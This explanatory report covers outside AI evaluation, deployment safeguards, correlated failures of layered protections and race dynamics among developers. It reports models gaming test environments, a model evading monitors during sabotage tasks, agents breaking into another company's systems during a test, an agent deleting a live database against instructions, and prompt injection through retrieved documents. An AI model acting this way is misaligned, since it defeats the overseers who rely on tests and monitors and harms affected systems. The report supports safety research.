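# Outside evaluation and deployment safeguards alongside AI developers' own safety work

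## Developers, outside evaluators and deployers: who does which safety work

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable AI models, and their own staff do most of the work to keep them safe. They test each model for dangerous abilities, look for signs of misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend) and decide whether to release it. Safety work also includes third-party evaluation, in which an organisation separate from the developer assesses a model, a safeguard or a claim about safety. It also includes deployment safeguards, which are controls that act while a model is in use, such as a filter that blocks certain requests, a monitor that checks for suspicious activity or a limit on who gets access.

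The deployer, meaning whoever runs the model for its users, operates the deployment safeguards. For the most capable models, the deployer is usually the developer, which keeps the model on servers it controls and sells access. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the trained model for anyone to download, and whoever runs a copy decides which controls stay on.

### Evaluation, red-teaming, audit and safeguard

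An evaluation tests what a system can do or tends to do. Researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. In June 2026, for example, the nonprofit METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a suite of software tasks to estimate how long a task the model could handle. Some evaluations look at a company's safety procedures instead.

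In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail. With a chatbot they might use role-play, misleading instructions or repeated questioning, the methods that Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* lists. An input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent is a jailbreak. The target need not be the model, though. In work that METR published in March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems with which Anthropic monitors AI agents inside the company, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.)

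Experts can assess a model's potential for harm without red-teaming its safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who tried biological scenarios of their own devising on a "helpful-only" model, one that answers any request, harmful or not. They scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. A red team would have attacked a particular safeguard, but this model had none. The panel's job was to estimate how much harm the safeguards would have to prevent.

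An auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using information that the public does not have. If a developer has promised in writing to run certain tests before each release, for example, an auditor would go through its internal records to see whether staff ran them and whether the results support what the company announced. Evaluators already do some of this when they review a developer's written risk assessments, but there are few agreed standards to audit against. The evaluators who spoke to NPR knew of no common rules for how they work with developers or what their reports must include, although several organisations have voluntarily adopted a set of minimum conditions.

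While all of these activities produce information, a deployment safeguard stops, or at least detects, unsafe use of a model. Anthropic released its latest model in September 2026 in two forms, which its *System Card* (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that keep it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can be used for defence and attack.

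### The outside bodies

Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Several of the best-known outside evaluators are nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies how much models can do without human help and whether a developer could lose control of them. Transluce evaluates the behaviour of AI systems and reviews developers' own tests. SecureBio specialises in biology. Another prominent evaluator, Apollo Research, focuses on whether a model might covertly work against its developer's intentions and whether anyone would notice.

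Governments have their own institutes. The United Kingdom's has built up a large testing team since November 2023 to give governments an empirical picture of how safe frontier systems are; it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The American institute, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that, as of 8 November 2026, CAISSI had no permanent leader, had stopped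 publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Both countries belong to a ten-member network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, it works on the science of measurement, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

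The rest are commercial firms. Accenture, a consulting company, evaluates Anthropic's models and safety practices. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, and in November 2026 it agreed to do so at OpenAI.

### From training to daily use

Developers run internal evaluations throughout training, partly because a weakness is easier to fix before the model is finished. They also need controls at this stage because they now train and test models as agents that can use tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. On 16 October, three US government agencies responded to risks of this kind with ten voluntary practices for training and evaluation, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. They include giving agents the least access that the task requires, restricting network connections to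 an approved list, and building ways to shut an agent down quickly. The agencies advise developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit any remaining gaps.

Outsiders have seen little of this stage. Until recently they often tested only a model's final checkpoint (saved version) shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders have begun to get earlier access. Under the agreements reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success at tasks).

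The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer uses its own model inside the company. This can start long before public release. The main control is monitoring, in which other software reviews what the agents do and flags what looks wrong. Apollo Research holds that some of the most severe risks arise at this stage because a misaligned model could, for instance, try to corrupt the training of its successor. How bad that would be depends on the model, but equally on whether the company's monitors cover every use and how its staff respond to alarms. Outside evaluators therefore have to examine the company's procedures as well as the model, and they can also attack the monitors directly. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the monitors at OpenAI and found several new vulnerabilities.

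Testing before release has the longest public record of any stage. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the two steps developers usually follow. They first assess whether the model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability, such as being able to give substantial help with building a biological weapon. If it does, they add protections, test whether those work, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

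Outsiders can take part in either step. Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, because a model that refuses dangerous questions reveals little about whether it knows the answers. For this reason, OpenAI has given some testers versions both with and without safety measures. It has also let some testers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

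Time is often the tighter limit. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the outside evaluator with the longest continuous access to OpenAI's GPT-5 had between two and three weeks. NPR found that SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, instead of the agreed five, and narrowed the scope of its work. The voluntary standard that SecureBio follows suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty business days.

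For METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails), access to the raw chain of thought, and written answers to a risk questionnaire. The model exploited flaws in the test environment so often that METR (2026) did not regard its main measurement as robust. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this largely on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

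The developer decides whether to release a model. It usually publishes a system card with the model, which describes the model's abilities and the tests used to assess them, and may summarise outsiders' findings. Some evaluators also publish their own reports. The developer also decides at this point who may use which version, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos.

Once a model is in daily use, safety depends mostly on the safeguards. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment whenever the model uses tools on a customer's behalf, with a system similar to the one it uses internally. This requires significant computing power. In OpenAI's own tests, the model could sometimes evade the internal monitors when asked to perform certain acts of sabotage, so monitoring reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Outside evaluators can test a public model without anyone's permission. METR's *How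 we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations of Chinese models that METR carried out without the companies' involvement. However, outside evaluators cannot see what the monitors have caught unless the developer shares it.

### From two models in 2023 to a pledge by six companies

Outside testing of this kind is recent. METR began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023. In the first half of that year, it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. Its access was poor. With GPT-4, the team had only early versions, not the final one, which could process more text at once and solved problems better. The team also could not fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen examples and can bring out abilities that ordinary questioning misses. OpenAI acknowledged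 that a reliable judgment would need both the final version and fine-tuning.

Some readers nevertheless mistook the exercise for an audit. METR clarified that it had audited neither model and had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. The work consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect a release.

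METR lists no model evaluation between March 2023 and August 2024, and in 2024 safety researchers increasingly complained that developers hardly used outside evaluators. These critics could find one recent case of access before release, a limited arrangement between Google DeepMind and the British institute. They slightly overstated the problem, since Google had also given several independent groups some weeks with Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn its safety filters down or off. When developers pointed to their external red-teaming, the critics replied that, by their rough count, a red-teamer spent about ten hours on a model, whereas specialists had spent something like ten thousand hours building a suite of evaluations.

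Much had changed by late 2026. METR alone lists fourteen evaluations from August 2024 to September 2026, eleven of them in partnership with the developer. On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Anthropic has since begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and it also works with SecureBio and Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, both judged the terms weaker than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised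 in September.

However, more frequent evaluations do not by themselves give outside evaluators a formal oversight role. In June 2026, METR still included a note with its GPT-5.6 Sol report warning readers not to treat it as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. According to METR, OpenAI did not use that right to change the conclusions. METR had given much the same caveat about its 2023 work.

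### The developers' shared position

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, set out its members' view that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but do not replace them. Internal teams know their own systems in depth, while outsiders bring independent methods, specialist knowledge and a fresh perspective. The Forum sees three uses for outsiders. They can confirm a developer's work by rerunning its tests or checking its reasoning, test the same safety claim with their own methods, or supply expertise or extra staff that the developer lacks, for example in highly specialised or classified areas.

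OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, shows why it can be useful for outsiders to review a developer's safety tests instead of repeating them. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm. Finding out took large experiments that few organisations outside the major developers could run, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results. It changed its final procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

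It is hard to dispute at present that outsiders cannot replace the internal teams. Even METR relied on information from OpenAI for its verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also saw that no ordinary test before release could settle whether continued training makes models behave better or only makes them better at escaping the monitors. An evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to answer that question. This supports the Forum's claim about the value of inside knowledge, but it is equally a reason to give outsiders more access. The Forum's paper committed its members to very little on such access. It said that developers use outside assessment "where appropriate" and left the timing and depth to them.

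## What several layers of protection add, and when they fail together

Internal teams, outside evaluators and deployment safeguards all miss things, but each may catch what the others miss. Layered safety, or defence in depth, means using several protections so that harm occurs only if every one of them fails. Nuclear engineers have long worked this way. They design a plant to run reliably, but they also add surveillance and prepare emergency responses in case it does not. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse.

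People usually picture layered safety as a row of slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a protection, each hole is a condition in which it fails, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) describes how the psychologist James Reason developed the model over about ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall. Reason wanted to move attention away from the person who made the last mistake. His *Human error* (2000) contrasts blaming individuals for forgetfulness or inattention with studying the conditions they work under and building defences against their errors.

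His theory places failures at four levels, which Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues list as unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, supervision, and organisational influence. Failures at the higher levels matter most for layered safety because they can weaken several layers at once. If managers bring a release date forward, for example, the internal team and the outside evaluator both lose testing time.

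### Barriers and checks

Some protections are barriers, which stop harm directly, such as a filter that blocks a request for help with a dangerous pathogen or a permission system that keeps an agent out of a database. Others, including outside evaluations, are checks, which only give someone information for a decision. When testers from METR and Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitors, the discovery could improve the monitors only if OpenAI's staff acted on it.

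For this reason, it is a mistake to count an evaluation as one more slice of cheese. Suppose an evaluator finds 90% of the serious flaws in a developer's models and the developer fixes half of what the evaluator reports. The evaluation then removes 45% of the flaws. A perfect evaluator would raise this only to 50%, whereas a developer that fixed everything would raise it to 90%. (The numbers are invented, but many arrangements for outside evaluation put far more effort into the finding than into the fixing.)

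A monitor that halts an agent automatically is a barrier, while one that sends an alert to staff is a check until somebody responds. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider and underground experiments, treats a barrier's response time as separate from its reliability, robustness and independence. Even an accurate alert may be too late if staff don't read it until the next morning.

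Checks also influence which barriers exist. If tests underestimate a model's dangerous capabilities, the developer may release it without its strongest safeguards. The missing barrier is then a result of the failed check, not an independent failure.

### The arithmetic of independent and shared failures

Suppose that three barriers each miss 10% of attacks and that their failures are independent, so that knowing one barrier missed an attack tells you nothing about whether the next one will. The share of attacks that gets past all three is:

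0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that half of each barrier's misses come from one cause that defeats all three. Perhaps none of them can handle requests in a certain language. The calculation has two parts:

- The shared cause defeats all three barriers on 5% of attacks.
- On the other 95%, each barrier misses just enough to bring its own total to 10%. That rate is (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. All three miss by coincidence on 0.95 × 0.053³ of attacks, or about 0.014%.

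The total is about 5%, fifty times the earlier figure. Each barrier still misses exactly 10%, so testing them one at a time would show no difference.

These numbers are illustrative, and half is a large share. Reliability engineers call the share of failures that has a common cause the beta factor, one of the ratio parameters that *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) mentions in its review of earlier work. The same calculation with other values gives:

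| Share of each barrier's misses with a common cause | Attacks that pass three barriers | Attacks that pass four barriers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Even if only one miss in a hundred has a common cause, twice as many attacks get through three barriers as when none do. A fourth barrier cuts failures to a tenth when there is no common cause, but achieves almost nothing when a tenth of the misses have one. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for AI guardrails, proves a general version of this. However many layers designers add, the failure rate they can guarantee never falls below the probability of the common cause, which they can lower only by working on that cause.

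The simple multiplication also assumes that every barrier can act on every attack, though only one may be able to act on a particular attack. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an example of an AI assistant with made-up detection rates. If an attacker types a malicious instruction directly, the model refuses 60% of the time, a filter on incoming text catches 70% of the rest and a filter on answers catches half of what remains, so 6% gets through. If the attacker hides the instruction in a document that the assistant later retrieves, the model alone lets 80% through, and the incoming filter lowers this only to 76% because it never processes the document. If a user asks for files they have no right to read, none of the three layers helps, and only access control on the files does.

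In the accidents Reason described, the holes line up by chance, but an attacker can look for the place where they line up, try again after each failure and tell others what worked. If 0.1% of attacks succeed, someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. A low average failure rate is therefore less reassuring against a persistent attacker than against accidents.

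### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The classic evidence against assuming that layers of protection fail independently comes from software. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions together and taking the majority answer. Aircraft and railway systems already used pairs of separately written programs. The promised reliability depended on the versions failing independently, which nobody had properly tested.

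Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program from a single specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. This produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on one million random test cases and compared its output with that of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

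Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their observed rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of about 100 against a threshold of 2.33.

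About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers at limited numerical precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot one of the possible arrangements. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities, so the mistakes did not come from one university's teaching. The researchers did not blame the specification either. One explanation they offered is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so capable people working independently still make mistakes in the same places.

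Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that they described it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson stated the experiment's real limits themselves. It used one problem, the programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and the result might not extend to other software. They also did not claim that using several versions is useless. A system with several versions can still be more reliable than one with a single version, but by less than the multiplication predicts.

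The finding has since held for programs written by AI. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, using 23 models between them, write 48 versions of the same launch program and found substantial common failures. This matters for companies that use AI to write, defend and test software, because the models may have been alike from the start in ways that the 27 students were not.

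### Shared failures among AI protections

Alignment techniques, which developers use to give a model the aims they intend, are an obvious place to look for the same problem. Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions that might make a technique fail. They found the most overlap among the cheapest techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer.
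- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces or supplements the human ratings with those of an AI system that applies written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgments of a weaker supervisor.

In Dung and Mai's analysis, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation could all fail if capabilities become very advanced or jump suddenly, if a model learns early in training to pretend that it has the intended aims, if judging an answer is no easier than producing one, or if what the model learns in training carries over badly to new situations. None of the three rules out emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly in many other areas. The only difference is that RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation could also fail if AI systems collude, whereas RLHF takes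 its feedback from humans. A developer who used all three would therefore have something much closer to one layer of protection than three.

Other techniques have fewer failure modes in common. In a debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It may not work on a deceptive model, but Dung and Mai think it could work against emergent misalignment, where debate would not help. They therefore recommend research on combining the two. However, according to their table, six of the seven techniques, including these two, would fail if what a model learned in training generalized badly.

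Dung and Mai call this theoretical exercise highly exploratory. They chose the techniques and the conditions, judged each pair by argument, and did not estimate how likely any of the conditions is. Two techniques that share five failure conditions might rarely fail together if those conditions are rare. The analysis also leaves out safety evaluations and monitoring, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they work so differently. The paper therefore gives a reason not to count each alignment technique as an independent protection, and modest support for adding protections outside the model.

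*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how often several jailbreak defences, all protecting the same underlying model, failed on the same cases. It found that 71% of the association between their failures came from how hard it was to get each harmful behaviour out of the model with no defences, and the rest was no larger than the variation from repeating the attack. The researchers had expected the shared model to explain the overlap. The result looks a lot like Knight and Leveson's hard parts of the problem, but the researchers could not rule out that their test prompts or automatic grader had produced some of the overlap. They also never varied the underlying model, so it could still be a cause.

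*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that two protections can make up for each other's weaknesses. The researchers trained language models from scratch after removing text on biology that could help someone build a weapon. The filtered models did badly on questions about such topics, even after the researchers, acting as attackers, trained them further on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing material. But filtering did not stop the models from using a passage containing the answer when the researchers supplied one, as a search tool would.

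Circuit-breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing on harmful topics, had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It made the models much worse at using a passage in the prompt, but further training quickly undid it, even on harmless Wikipedia text. Models with both protections resisted several kinds of attack better than models with either one alone.

The researchers then combined the attacks, training the model further and also giving it the passage, and none of the defences held. The further training could wear down the circuit-breaking while the passage supplied what the filter had removed, so each attack dealt with the protection that the other could not. The defences could therefore fail together without a common cause. An outside test that tries one attack at a time would have missed this failure.

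The combined attack matters more for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. An attacker cannot freely retrain a model that stays on the developer's servers, so keeping the weights secure adds another barrier. The models tested were also small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and the tests measured harmless knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to carry out a biological attack.

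### When a model guards itself

Developers often tell a model to follow safety rules and then use the same model to check whether it did, which Baracaldo (2026) argues in *From Alignment to Access Control* is still only one layer of protection. She advises against having a model guard itself because the second copy is open to the same jailbreaks as the first. Written instructions only guide the model, and further safety training reduces its weaknesses without removing them. She describes an agent that deleted a company's live database after users had clearly told it to make no changes. A permission system that blocked the agent from deleting anything would have stopped it, however the model interpreted its instructions.

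Using a different model as the monitor helps less than one might hope. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that the same input can fool both a model and its judge if the two come from the same family. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research across many pairs of models which found that errors became more alike as models became more capable, and that judge models favoured models similar to themselves. If that trend continues, replacing an old monitor with a newer, better one could lower the miss rate but raise the share of misses that the monitor has in common with the model it monitors.

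Despite Baracaldo's objection, a second copy of the same model can add protection if the two copies have different permissions. In a design that Darapaneni and colleagues describe, one model reads untrusted documents and can only return a structured summary, while another can use tools but never reads the documents. Even if the two models are identical, a malicious instruction in a document reaches only the one that cannot act on it. The design fails if an attacker can pass the instruction along in the summary, which leaves the assistant with a single layer of protection.

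### Causes that could defeat internal, outside and deployment layers together

An outside evaluation can fail in the same way as a developer's own safety work, even though the evaluator works for a different organisation. *SAGE* lists shared training data, base models, infrastructure and definitions of what to forbid as reasons why layers fail together, and organisations can have most of these in common.

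A shared test set is perhaps the most likely reason for several layers to fail together. Suppose a developer uses a public set of dangerous biology questions to decide whether a model needs safeguards, an outside evaluator uses the same set to confirm the result, and engineers use it again to tune the filter. None of the three then covers a dangerous topic that the set omits. The developer's and evaluator's results will agree, which will look like confirmation. The same thing can happen with the list of dangers to test for. If everyone tests for biological and cyber risks because those are the categories in the developer's safety policy, nobody is responsible for a harm that falls outside them.

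Monitors used at different stages can share a weakness. OpenAI's internal and public monitors for GPT-6 Astra are similar, so if outside testers find a flaw in one, OpenAI can fix both. Until the flaw is fixed, a model that has learned to evade the internal monitor may also be able to evade the public one. If an evaluator used the same model to grade test results, the outside check would have the same weakness.

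A third way layers can fail together is by relying on the same information. An evaluator who relies on the developer's account of how it trained the model, or on results from benchmarks the developer ran, inherits any mistakes in them, even if the developer hid nothing. For example, if the developer's staff never noticed that their logs left out some of the agents' activity, an evaluator who relies on an honest summary of those logs will miss that activity too.

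Finally, all the findings may go to the same decision-maker. If the developer's leadership is determined to release a model, the internal team and the outside evaluator can both find the flaw and still not stop the release. Adding more checks does little to prevent this, because leadership already knows about the flaw and has decided to release the model anyway.

### What real diversity would require

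Knight and Leveson concluded that keeping programmers apart and hoping they make different mistakes may not work. They noted that hardware engineers look for ways components could fail together and then change the design. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* gives an example from particle detectors. Engineers can detect a cooling failure through flow, pressure or temperature, and a separate safety system can then cut the power. Protections are less likely to fail from a common cause if they measure different things, use different technologies, or depend on different signal paths and power supplies.

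Developers of AI agents can combine controls that interpret text with controls that do not. A cleverly worded instruction may get past both a model and a monitor built on a model, but it has no effect on a rule that blocks network connections to unapproved addresses. Such rules work only where the developer can define precisely what to forbid. Nobody can write a comparable rule for a conversation that gradually becomes useful to someone building a weapon, so developers still need models to judge that kind of misuse. They can use judges with different base models and training data, though *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* notes that researchers have found correlated errors even across models from different vendors.

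For an outside evaluator, diversity means writing some tests that neither the developer nor the people tuning its filters have used, examining some raw records as well as summaries, and being able to look for dangers not on the developer's list. Rerunning the developer's tests is still useful, mostly for catching errors in how its staff ran them.

A layer that fails in different ways from the others may be less reliable on its own but still add more protection. If one barrier misses 10% of attacks, adding a second that misses only 5%, all of which the first also misses, lets 5% through. Adding one that misses 30% but fails independently lets 3% through. Dung and Mai therefore suggest that researchers should often prefer techniques that fail in unusual ways over more reliable ones that fail in the usual way. However, each added filter also blocks some legitimate requests. In a hypothetical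 example from Darapaneni and colleagues, two filters together wrongly refuse 4.9% of them.

Testers can measure whether layers are in fact diverse by running the same attacks, including combined ones, against all of them together and counting how often every layer fails. A tester who makes 3,000 independent attempts without a success can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.1%, but only for attacks of the kind tried. Protection against a catastrophe may need a far lower rate. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at such low failure rates, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, and that expert judgment is too weak a basis for it. A developer who multiplies the miss rates of several AI safeguards to get a very low combined rate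 is making the same assumption, with less experience of how the components fail.

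## How competition affects safety work inside AI companies

A developer's leadership decides how much safety testing to pay for, how long to wait for the results and whether a bad result should hold up a release. Competition can push each of these decisions towards less safety, even at a company whose staff care a great deal about it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned of this as chief executive of Anthropic, writing that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. The argument has five steps:

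1. Some safety work costs time, computing power or sales.
2. The developer bears these costs, while much of the benefit goes to others.
3. A rival that skips the work gains an advantage.
4. Developers therefore do too little of it, especially when it delays a release or is likely to produce bad news.
5. People who don't bear the costs should therefore do some of it.

Plenty of safety work also benefits developers commercially. Training a chatbot to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so developers need no outside pressure to do it. The argument for outside pressure concerns work with commercial drawbacks, such as an extra month of testing or a filter that turns away legitimate customers along with a few dangerous ones. Anthropic acknowledged such drawbacks in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. Tech Trenches' *Same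 Song, New Ticker* points out that the company warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

A developer might do too little of this work even if it had no rivals. Suppose a test costs the developer 4 and prevents an average of 10 in harm, but only 3 of that harm would have fallen on the developer, through lawsuits or lost customers. The developer loses 1 by running the test, although society as a whole gains 6. (These numbers are invented.)

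A serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to a warning in Anthropic's prospectus quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A developer that prevents such an incident therefore protects its competitors for free. If it releases its model later than they do, it may also lose customers to them.

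### A two-developer example

Imagine that developers A and B are about to release similar models. Each can complete a set of safety tests or skip them and release sooner. The payoffs below are made up and include both profits and the developer's own losses if something went wrong.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 5, B gets 10 |
| **A skips** | A gets 10, B gets 5 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

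If B tests, A gets 10 by skipping and 8 by testing. If B skips, A gets 6 by skipping and 5 by testing. A therefore does better by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both skip and get 6 each, though each would have got 8 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A may want everyone to test and still skip, because its own testing would not change what B does.

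Now suppose that skipping tests costs a developer 3, perhaps through a fine or a lost contract. A developer that skips then gets 7 if its rival tests and 3 if its rival skips, while one that tests still gets 8 and 5 in the same two cases. Testing is better either way, so both developers test and neither incurs the penalty.

For testing to be the better choice, the penalty for skipping safety tests must be greater than 2, which is what a developer gains by skipping them when its rival tests. The penalty must also be likely enough. If a developer loses 3 only when someone finds out, the chance of discovery must be above two-thirds. If that chance is 50%, the penalty must be more than 4. Outside evaluators could therefore change a developer's behaviour by making skipped tests harder to hide, even if they ran no safety tests themselves.

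Developers release models several times a year, so they can respond to each other's choices. One developer could promise to keep testing for as long as a competitor does. If both care enough about future releases, that may work without any penalty, but only if the first developer can tell whether its competitor really tested.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled a more general version in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

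A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team does not care which team succeeds, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than letting a rival win. However, with *n* teams, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

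*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ is at least *en*, the teams choose full safety. A large μ means capability affects the outcome much more than risk-taking does, so a team gains little by reducing safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

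| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and reducing the number of teams usually does too. More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own. This is awkward for outside evaluators, who publish that kind of information, but it need not count against publication because real developers already know a good deal about their own models. When teams know their own capabilities, learning everyone else's lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged in the cases in the table, but raises it when μ is large.

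When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The leading team can therefore be careful if it is far ahead, but it cuts its precautions to keep a narrow lead.

In this simplified model, the race happens once, the winner takes everything, and safety never attracts customers or employees, so the percentages are not estimates for today's industry. But the idea that a developer can be cautious only while it has a lead appears, almost unchanged, in Anthropic's current safety policy.

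### Anthropic's pause pledge and its replacement

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained this promise. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy defined capability levels and the protections each would require, and that Anthropic committed to pausing if it lacked those protections.

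Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. One of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

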